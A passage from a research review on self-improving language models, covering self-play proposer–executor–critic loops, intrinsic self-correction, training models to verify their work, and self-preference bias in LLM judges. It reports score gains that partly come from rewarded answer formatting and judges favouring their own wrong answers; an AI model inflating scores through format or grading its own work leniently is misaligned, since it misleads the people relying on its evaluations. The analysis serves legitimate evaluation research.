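Some of the improvement may come from formatting, because the tests score only what the model puts inside its answer tags, and training rewards it for using those tags. In the version with 16 seed questions, the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, rose from 78.20 to 92.28, which accounted for a fifth of the improvement in the overall average. Practice on puzzles is unlikely to have improved the model's reading that much.

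None of the ablations rewarded the model for format alone, which would have shown how much of the gain came from format. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) ran that control in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, on a similar system built on the same base model. The share of the gain that came from format evidently depends a lot on the task. On linear equations, their full method raised accuracy from 44.0% to 60.0%, and a reward for format alone raised it to 55.3%, about 70% of the gain. On three-digit multiplication, the full method raised accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8%, and the format reward raised it to 82.6%, only about a fifth of the gain.

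The 2.63-point loss without critic training is weak evidence that training taught the critic to judge better, because the critic was rewarded only for well-formatted output. Formatting does matter, since the system often has to fall back on a neutral score when it can't find one. But removing the format reward lowered performance by just 0.43 points. If that ablation removed the reward for every role, it left the critic with no reward at all and should have done at least as much damage as skipping critic training. The results have no error bars, and I suspect that differences of about two points between these runs are partly chance.

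The question filter gives better evidence that the critic's verdicts are informative. When it was removed, the average fell by 3.72 points. Nearly all of the loss was on the eight benchmarks that did not resemble the seed questions, where the average fell from 43.96 to 33.14. On the Olympiad mathematics benchmark, the score fell from 32.46 to 19.40. The model could apparently tell many bad questions from good ones, even though it had written them. This result covers only its verdicts on questions, and Chen, Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for its verdicts on answers.

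Some scores also fell. On AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best setting scored 35.54, against 39.76 for the base model, while the version with 16 seed questions scored 44.58. The percentages fit a test of 83 problems, so each change is about four problems and could be luck. All these results come from one model with three billion weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues expect larger models to gain more but leave that to future work.

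### Agreement as the critic

A model can also grade itself without giving a verdict. In the system built by Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, the executor answers each question several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. They considered comparing the executor's answer with a solution from the proposer, but rejected the idea because the two roles share weights and are "equally susceptible to error", which makes agreement between them unreliable. For programming tasks, the proposer writes five tests, and the executor's reward is the fraction its program passes.

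Voting removes occasional slips, but it can't remove an error that the model repeats in most of its samples. It therefore only partly answers the objection that Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues themselves raised.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, measured how often such votes are right. Their proposer (the "Challenger") and executor start as copies of one base model, but training then updates them separately. The proposer earns most when half of the executor's answers agree with the majority:

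$$R \propto 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where *p̂* is the share of answers that match. Unlike Multi-Agent Evolve, this reward does not keep rising as the executor does worse. But it does favour questions on which the executor is unsure, and on those questions the majority is most likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The majority answer was right on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Harder questions seem to account for much of the decline, since the first-round executor, kept fixed, scored 59% on the first set, 53% on the second and 47% on the third. GPT-4o makes mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline is large for samples of this size.

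Training on these labels still helped at first. R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average scores by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 points in general reasoning. The mathematics score fell after a fourth round.

Their most relevant experiment for shared errors compares this two-model system with a version in which one set of weights both proposes and answers.

| Round | Label accuracy, two models | Label accuracy, one model | Mathematics score, two models | Mathematics score, one model |
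|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 63.4% | 48.06 | 47.31 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 46.6% | 48.44 | 46.95 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 32.6% | 49.12 | 45.57 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.52 | 43.89 |

The accuracy figures for two models are lower than in the 200-question test, probably because this analysis used a different sample and Gemini as the reference. With shared weights, labels were less accurate in every round, and the mathematics score began to fall after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model answering its own questions becomes overconfident because of an internal bias.

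That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The two systems wrote different questions, so the single model may have faced harder ones. It also had to learn two jobs with one set of weights, and training for one may have interfered with the other. Having both executors answer both sets of questions would have separated these effects. The two-model system is also an imperfect comparison, because both of its models began with the same knowledge and gaps.

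Wrong labels probably aren't the only reason R-Zero eventually declines. The version with 0.6 billion weights began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still right, while the version with four billion kept improving until label accuracy had fallen to 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on its own output also reduces variety and amplifies biases. Multi-Agent Evolve went much longer without declining, with a single set of weights, but it started from a model that already followed instructions and it filtered its questions, so the two results don't conflict.

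### Training the critic to judge

Multi-Agent Evolve never rewards its critic for judging correctly, because it has no correct verdicts to compare against. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by building pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. The critic then learns to prefer that answer, regardless of its earlier verdict.

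Half of the pairs contain one answer from the executor and one from the proposer. The executor's answer should be better because only the executor has practised answering. For the other half, the system splits a task into three to five smaller ones, has the executor solve each, and combines the results. This combined answer should be better than the executor's answer from a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It preferred the executor's answer to the proposer's in 87.9% of comparisons at first and in about 66% later, when the tasks had become harder for both. The combined answers won only 21.1% of their comparisons in the first round, passed 50% in the fourth, and later reached 70% to 80%. Because training used equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, only about 55% of the first-round labels matched Claude's verdicts, barely above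 the 50% expected by chance.

J-Zero still improved through all ten rounds of the experiment. A version with a fixed critic matched it for three rounds, then levelled off and finished 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones. The critic also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of such judges. Its accuracy on hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more polished style, rose from 85.08% to 89.85%.

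In J-Zero, however, the critic is a separate model, a Skywork reward model trained to score answers. People helped curate the preference data behind the Skywork series, so the critic brings in outside knowledge even though the loop itself uses no data. Chu and colleagues leave a version with one model in all three roles to future work.

The constructed pairs are also limited as training data, because the proposer and executor begin as the same model. If both have learned the false claim that every map needs four colours, both their answers will contain that mistake, and the combined answer may too. The critic then learns from the pair to prefer one wrong answer to another, perhaps because its explanation is clearer.

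### What theory predicts for a single model

Chojecki's preprint on self-play, the source of the "Hallucination Barrier", divides a self-improving system into a generator that produces work, a verifier that scores it, and an updater that changes the model. An update reliably helps if its push toward real improvement outweighs the noise from generating and verifying, and that noise does more harm when updates are larger. Chojecki predicts that when a single model both generates and verifies, improvement will usually stall unless something makes verification more reliable.

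Multi-Agent Evolve's gains don't refute this, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Checking an answer may also be easier than finding one, even for the same model. Larger batches or more votes reduce random error in the verdicts, but they don't correct a shared misconception, which changes the direction in which the average update points. More data would only make the model follow that direction more reliably.

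The solver-verifier gap model starts from the difference between how well a model solves problems and how well it checks solutions. In a simple form, let *s* be the executor's ability and *v* the critic's, measured on one scale, with

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\,(v-s), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \beta\,(v-s), \qquad 0 \le \beta < \alpha$$

The executor learns faster when the critic is further ahead, and the critic improves more slowly or not at all. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and the executor's total gain is

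$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,(v_0 - s_0)$$

If the critic starts 10 points ahead of the executor and stays fixed (β = 0), the executor gains 10 points and stops. If the critic instead improves half as fast as the executor, the executor gains 20. If there is no gap at the start, the executor gains nothing. A model that uses one set of weights for both roles can therefore still improve if it is better at checking than at solving, and training the executor may also improve the critic.

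J-Zero's results fit this pattern, since the executor stopped improving sooner with a fixed critic. R-Zero's fit less well, because the equations allow the executor to level off but never get worse, and R-Zero's single-model version lost 3.42 points between its first and fourth rounds. The equations also reduce each role to one number, but a critic can be well ahead of the executor on average and still share its mistake about map colouring. The gap on that topic is then zero or negative.

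### Errors nobody has measured together

No published study seems to have measured how often the proposer, executor and critic are all wrong on the same question. R-Zero comes closest, but it has no separate critic, and its label accuracy depends on both the difficulty of the questions and the skill of the executor. The scores from Multi-Agent Evolve measure whether the final model got better, but not whether its three roles made the same mistakes during training.

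Such a measurement would be fairly simple. For each question in a sample, people or a reliable outside check would record whether the question was sound, the answer right and the critic's verdicts correct. If the proposer were wrong on 10% of questions, the executor on 40% and the critic on 20%, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 8 questions in 1,000. Finding 40 in 1,000 would be strong evidence that the errors are linked.

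One could test how much of that link comes from shared weights by repeating the training with a different model as the critic and keeping the prompts and starting questions the same. Chen, Wang and colleagues already used a Nemotron model to grade their benchmarks, and it could have served as the critic. But it would also have been a stronger critic, so the experiment would also need one from another model series that was about as capable as Qwen2.5-3B.

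## Asking a model to find and correct its own mistakes

A model that accepts its own wrong answer may lack the knowledge needed to see the mistake, or may have it and not use it. The false acceptance looks the same in both cases. A different prompt or a little training might bring out knowledge the model already has, but a model without that knowledge can recheck its answer any number of times and still miss the mistake. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its own answer with no outside feedback.

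### Early gains that came from the answer key

By 2023, several research groups had reported that models improved their answers considerably by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (not the group behind R-Zero) tested that claim in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They had each model answer a question, review its answer, and use the review to answer again, for up to two rounds.

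| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no feedback | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column follows the method of the earlier studies. After each answer, the experimenters checked it against the correct one and let the model revise it only if it was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, that alone produces a large gain. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the commonsense questions wrong at first, and each question has five options. Two random guesses among the four remaining options would include the right one half the time, which would raise the score to 87.9% without any reasoning.

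Without the key, a revision can also spoil a right answer. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks, then

$$\text{accuracy after revision} = a + (1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

The answer key sets *b* to zero. Without it, a model that starts with mostly right answers can easily lose more accuracy than it gains. GPT-4 started at 95.5% in mathematics, so even if it had repaired every mistake, breaking 4.7% of its right answers would have cancelled the gain. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the mathematics questions, and its changes more often turned a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Huang and colleagues also tried other wordings of the review request, and accuracy still fell.

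Huang and colleagues found two more reasons to doubt the earlier gains from self-correction. In one study, the model had received full task instructions only when it was asked to revise its answer. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. Reviewing also uses extra computation, which could go into more attempts instead. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, reached 83.0% in mathematics, but a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

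Accuracy fell because of false rejections, where the model abandoned correct work. False acceptances, where the model keeps incorrect work, are a bigger problem in a self-graded loop. Accuracy after revision doesn't measure them separately or show whether the model could have recognised the mistakes it left alone.

### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) addresses that last question by showing a model the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the wrong answer appears in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. If the model corrects the mistake only when it appears in the user's message, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it fails to correct the mistake in its own turn.

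The test has three sets of questions. The first has trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 with the answer 3. For the second, GPT-4.1 planted one mistake in each of 1,313 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The third has 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models really made, though not the models under test. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$B = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the model's own turn}}{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the user's message}}$$

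On the trivial questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own turn, a blind spot of 57.2%. Its average over the three sets was 41.4%. Fourteen open models that answered without first reasoning at length averaged 64.5%. (Four of them, from the Qwen3 series, can reason at length, but Tsui ran them with that mode switched off.)

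| Average accuracy of the 14 models | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Mistake in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no arithmetic, so the models already had what they needed to correct the answer.

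Tsui's training experiment supports the same reading. Common training datasets for ordinary chat models contain almost no examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, whereas those for reasoning models contain many. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical mistakes, so it presumably learned to recheck its work rather than new mathematics. Reasoning models, which get much more training of this kind, had little or no blind spot, although the Qwen3 models still had one with their reasoning mode off. Many newer models reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure is probably too high for them.

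Tsui also compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) in the two conditions. When Llama-3.1-8B processed a mistake in its own turn, subtracting the average difference raised its accuracy in school mathematics only from 1.9% to 3.4%, but subtracting three times that difference raised it to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly shifted the activations in that direction, so it seems to work differently. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) claim that a blind spot exists exactly when a measure of how disturbances grow inside the model is at least 1. But they explain the effect of "Wait" with a value of 0.95, at which, under their own theorem, there should be no blind spot. Their account remains unverified.

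The two conditions differ in more than who seems to have made the mistake. A model can stop after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, but a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects. A critic that gets the work in a separate request, as in Voyager and Multi-Agent Evolve, always has to reply, so this blind spot should matter less there.

The blind spot is also a ratio, so a high one doesn't mean that the model could have corrected most of its mistakes. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right only 18.1% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message, but its blind spot was 89% because it was right 2.0% of the time when the mistake was in its own output.

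The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so "Wait" always follows a mistake, much as the answer key ensured in the early studies. It measures *r*, the share of mistakes repaired, but not *b*, the share of right answers broken. Anyone who added "Wait" after every answer would need to know both.

### Mistakes a model makes by itself

A model may well be able to solve a problem when somebody else planted the mistake in the solution, but it is less likely to be able to when it made the mistake itself. Planted mistakes are therefore good for showing that a model can catch mistakes, but bad for estimating how many of its own mistakes it would catch.

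In a smaller test with real mistakes, Tsui put three models' own earlier errors on mathematics and factual questions into a user's message. The models, which had seven or eight billion parameters, corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B had corrected 65.2% of the planted mistakes in school mathematics under the same condition, but only 9.9% of its own on one collection of mathematics problems. The olympiad-level problems in that collection explain a little of the difference, since the figure rises to 12.4% without them.

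Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that a model knew enough to catch. That bound may be slightly too high, because a model that tried the question again would sometimes get it right by luck. For the other 90% or so, the test can't distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to look closely. Still, models left most of their own mistakes uncorrected even when those mistakes were moved into a user's message.

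A low false-acceptance rate on planted mistakes is therefore weak evidence about a critic that judges its own model's work.

### Judging a mistake the model could not repair

The best evidence that missing knowledge can affect both roles comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each. Each version contained a different kind of mistake, such as a reversed condition or a missing essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the 2,000 faulty answers with and without feedback on how to fix them. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had removed the mistake, and its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators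 on a sample.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on the 574 cases in which Qwen3-8B had removed a mistake with feedback but not without it. In each case, only one of Qwen's two revisions was right, and they asked Gemini which was better. Gemini had also revised the same faulty answers itself. It chose the right revision 87.7% of the time where it had removed the mistake without feedback, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback.

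Gemini was more likely to fail as a critic when it had failed, as an executor, to find and fix the planted mistake by itself. This is what one would expect if it lacked the same knowledge in both roles. Self-preference can't explain the difference, because Gemini wrote neither revision. It also didn't have to produce a correction as a critic, because one of the two answers already contained it.

But the judge was still right on 72.2% of the harder group, so it was not simply guessing. These mistakes may also be hard for any model to detect, in which case the link reflects general difficulty rather than a gap peculiar to Gemini. Another comparison suggests that differences in style and content also distract the judge. On the 205 faulty answers that Gemini 3 Flash could fix only with feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right one of Flash's two revisions, which also differed in style and content,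 in just 54.6% of cases. When it compared the original answers with the faulty versions, which differed by little more than the planted mistake, it chose the original 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of mistake. Even if all its failures in that second comparison fell among the 205 cases, it would have been right on more than three-quarters of them, so it could evidently detect many of these mistakes when little else differed.

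A further experiment gives a rough idea of how many mistakes come from unused ability. The two models revised faulty answers after receiving different amounts of help. (These are the tabulated figures; those in the text are a few points lower for Qwen3-8B.)

| Feedback to the model | Mistakes removed, Gemini 3 Flash | Mistakes removed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a mistake | 89.7% | 59.5% |
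| What the mistake is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Without help, Gemini 3 Flash left 13.7% of the mistakes uncorrected. Telling it only that a mistake existed removed about a quarter of those, and telling Qwen3-8B the same removed about a fifth of its uncorrected mistakes. The models could presumably have found these mistakes by checking more closely. Full instructions removed between 60% and 70% of the remaining mistakes, so most of the benefit came from being told what was wrong or how to fix it.

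Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that user feedback contains information that is absent from the model's weights. That is plausible for real users, who know things about their own work that no model could. Their experiment can't establish this, because a model planted the mistakes and wrote the feedback. The researchers also studied 1,000 real conversations, but the automatic judgments of which revisions had worked agreed poorly with a human annotator's.

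### Where a second look works

Self-correction does help on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks that differ in how easy their answers are to check. The easiest to check was SAT, a puzzle that asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only means going through the formula clause by clause. The hardest to check were multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge.

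| Model | SAT, before and after | HLE, before and after | HLE: wrong answers repaired | HLE: right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

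On SAT, revision removed an average of 65.66% of the mistakes. It made 6% of Mistral's right answers wrong, and less than 1% of the other models'. The models seem to have been checking their answers rather than just changing them.

Scores on HLE also rose, but the gains are less encouraging because four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. They still gained overall because they started with so few right answers and so many wrong ones. Random guessing is right 20% of the time on a question with five options, and these four models all started below that. A model that scores below chance can improve just by switching to another option. In every model, most wrong answers stayed wrong.

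The formula for accuracy after revision reconciles these results with those of 2023. GPT-4 had little to gain and a lot to lose in school mathematics, while a weak model on HLE is in the opposite position. On SAT, a reliable check keeps *b* low. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with spending the same computation on other methods, such as voting, so the gains may not all come from checking.

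A model may fail to check an answer correctly even when the check is easy in principle. GPT-4, acting as a verifier, approved 38 of 45 invalid plans for stacking blocks, even though it was given all the rules and the whole plan. Newer models may do such checks better.

### Training a model to check its work

Multi-Agent Evolve rewards its critic only for the format of its verdicts. A different group, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), rewarded accuracy instead in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. Their models solved mathematics problems with known answers, and a program marked each solution right or wrong. The models then judged their own solutions and earned a reward when their verdict matched the program's. Another set of models was trained in the ordinary way to solve the problems.

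| Accuracy in judging another model's solutions | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The smallest model gained almost 17 points from training to judge. The largest gained five, hardly more than it gained from training to solve, so the advantage of training to judge may disappear in bigger models. Even in the best result, three in ten verdicts were wrong.

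In the middle row, training the three-billion-weight model to solve problems made it a worse judge of solutions, even though the training rewarded correct answers. This is a concern for Multi-Agent Evolve, which starts from the same model. It also weakens one hope for systems with shared weights, that a better executor will also be a better critic.

Training to judge also improved the models' own work. The smallest model averaged 21.7% on six mathematics tests, against 20.2% after training to solve. The largest scored about the same either way (38.4% and 38.9%) but wrote roughly a quarter as much text after training to judge. The smallest model's verdicts also became more useful. When Chen and colleagues used them to weight a vote among the model's answers to one set of science and mathematics questions, the untrained version's score fell from 14.3% to 10.7%, while the trained version's stayed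 at 16.2%. On three other sets, the trained version gained 1.2 to 3.4 points.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to check itself, at least in mathematics. But the training relied on an outside check, since every label depended on a known answer. Chen and colleagues also discarded any question the model got wrong on every attempt, because they considered such questions too hard to learn from. The model is most likely to have a gap in knowledge on those questions, so the training mainly covered mistakes that it sometimes avoids.

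### Which mistakes each remedy can reach

Suppose again that a model writes a program to count working days for a payroll. It has the information that the firm counts both the first day and the last, but its program leaves out the last. Asking the model to look again, or adding a well-placed "Wait", could fix the mistake, but the same request might also lead it to change correct programs. A specific check, such as working through a three-day period by hand, would lower that risk because it gives the model something definite to check the program against, as the formula does in SAT.

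If the model often forgets the last day but sometimes remembers it, training on cases with known answers should help, because it can learn from both its right and wrong attempts. It may then remember the last day in other programs too.

None of this helps with the public holiday introduced after the training data ended. The model leaves it out on every attempt, so Chen and colleagues' method would discard the question. If the model learned only that its total was wrong, it might recheck its arithmetic, which was correct. As with the firm's extra closing day, someone has to supply the date, but a loop where one model proposes, performs and grades the task doesn't include anyone, such as a payroll clerk, who could do so.

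## Whether model judges favour their own answers

A critic may also pass its own model's wrong answer because that model wrote it. *Self-preference* means that a judge scores its own output above equally good output from other models. If self-preference caused most false acceptances, hiding who wrote the work would be an easy remedy. Hiding authorship doesn't help a critic that lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake. By 2025 several studies had reported strong self-preference, but much of what they measured seems to have been the ordinary difficulty of judging answers.

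### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) drew attention to the problem. The study had models compare summaries of news articles and found that models better at recognising their own writing tended to favour it more. Some researchers took this as a sign of "situational awareness", meaning that a model uses information about itself.

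Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, linked the bias to familiar text instead. They measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of *n* words or word pieces,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th word after reading the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If it gave every word one in two, the perplexity is 2. A model tends to write words it considers likely, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. A judge that likes familiar text would then favour its own answers without recognising them, and it would favour another model's answers too if they read the same way.

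### When the judge's answers really are better

Both explanations assume a bias, but a model may choose its own answers because they are better. If its answers are better than a rival's on 80% of questions, a perfect judge would choose them 80% of the time, and so should the model. Its votes for its own answers therefore can't show bias unless we also know how good the answers are.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote of three other models as the "gold" judgment of quality. Its DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the gold judges give them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' ratings would have suggested mild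 self-preference by Qwen. On a sample of 100 questions, the gold judges agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

In symbols, let *δ* be how much better the judge's own answer is than its rival's and *b* the bonus that the judge adds to its own. The score is the average over questions of

$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which is zero if there is no bonus. This assumes that the judge can see the difference in quality as clearly as the gold judges can. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, but the model can't tell good answers from bad and votes at random. It gives itself a win rate of 50%, so its DBG score is 42 points, with no favouritism at all. Chen and colleagues measured 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 for the 14-billion-weight version, and concluded that larger models have less self-preference.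 The small model may simply have been guessing.

A regression can allow for poor judges. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human scores for 5,364 answers from nine models, and had the same models score them. In outline, they fitted

$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j \times [\text{own answer}] + \lambda \times [\text{same family}]$$

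Here *αⱼ* measures judge *j*'s general leniency, *βⱼ* how closely it follows the human scores, and *γⱼ* the bonus it gives its own work. Suppose *α* = 0, *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.25. If people scored two answers at 0.5, the judge would give 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to one from an unrelated model. A judge that scores at random would have *β* and *γ* close to zero, so its guessing would no longer count as bias.

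Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B gave a negative one. The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 0.02, roughly the size of the bonus.

The regression still can't separate favouritism from a shared gap in knowledge. If a judge overrates its own wrong answers because it believes them, but doesn't overrate other models' wrong answers, the excess appears in *γ*. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had larger bonuses for logical correctness than for most other qualities. One would expect shared mistakes to matter there, but favouritism could produce the same pattern.

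### Another model's wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compares how a judge evaluates its own wrong answers with how it evaluates other models' wrong answers to the same questions. A judge's wrong answers come mostly from questions it finds hard, and it may be unable to judge any answer to those questions accurately. If so, often voting for its own wrong answers would not be evidence of favouritism.

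Their test starts with a question on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference model's, because it was wrong or, on open-ended tasks, worse. The researchers show the judge the two answers in both orders and average the probability that it votes for its own. They then replace its answer with one from another model that lost to the same reference answer, and measure the average probability that the judge votes for the replacement. The difference between the two averages is the judge's self-preference on that question. If several other models also lost, the researchers average over them.

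Suppose the judge had answered "four" for the map that needs only three colours, and it votes for that answer over the correct one with a probability of 0.70. Two other models also got the question wrong, and the judge votes for their answers over the correct one with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, an average of 0.55. The judge's self-preference is the difference, 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, whereas earlier methods would have counted the whole 0.70 as self-preference.

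In one of the real cases, Qwen2.5-72B judged 20 mathematics problems that it had got wrong. It voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1%. This was 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, which must therefore have received 34.1%. The difference is one of the larger ones. On the same test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9%, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

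Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 16 models on nine datasets, re-running experiments from four earlier studies. On average, the judges' poor performance on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With that effect removed, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. No self-preference remained in the news-summary experiments based on those of Panickssery and colleagues, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points lower than other models' inferior summaries.

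The average hides a lot of variation, since most judges have little self-preference by this measure but a few have a good deal. When a judge treats its own mistakes more harshly than other models', the reduction exceeds 100%, which offsets judges that do favour themselves. The published figure matches the plain average over 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average reduction was 93%, yet seven of the 11 judges still favoured their own wrong answers by a statistically significant amount. Llama-3.3-70B did so by 23.3 points.

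Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably help. The remainder for Qwen2.5-7B disappeared on MMLU but rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points in mathematics.

### Larger judges with fewer errors and more favouritism

The test also reverses the earlier conclusion about size. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and gold judgments from *Beyond the Surface*, including those for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The percentages below are the judge's average probability of voting for an answer that should have lost.

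| Qwen2.5 judge | Own losing answer | Another model's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, whoever wrote the answer. The largest judge in the table voted for its own losing answers less than half as often as the smallest did, but still about twice as often as it voted for other models' losing answers. It made the fewest mistakes but showed the most favouritism, partly because it was good at rejecting other models' poor answers.

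Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reached a compatible conclusion using a different method. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers out of ten, and kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25. They subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that left out the judge's own answers. Among 20 models, the more capable ones did not generally show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Having judges compare answers on separate qualities before choosing reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

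### What the subtraction removes

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part they subtract to uncertainty. That fits a judge that guesses at random, but a judge can also be confidently wrong about any model's answers. A judge that wrongly treats every map as needing four colours will choose "four" whether it or another model wrote the answer. The result after subtraction is then close to zero, which is correct as a measure of favouritism because authorship had no effect. However, the subtracted part comes from a shared misconception rather than uncertainty.

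How evenly a judge's votes split on questions it had got wrong was also closely correlated with how evenly they split on other models' wrong answers (0.85). This suggests that authorship has little effect on how sure a judge is. It doesn't show that the judges were unsure rather than firmly mistaken, since a firm false belief would also produce similar splits in both cases.

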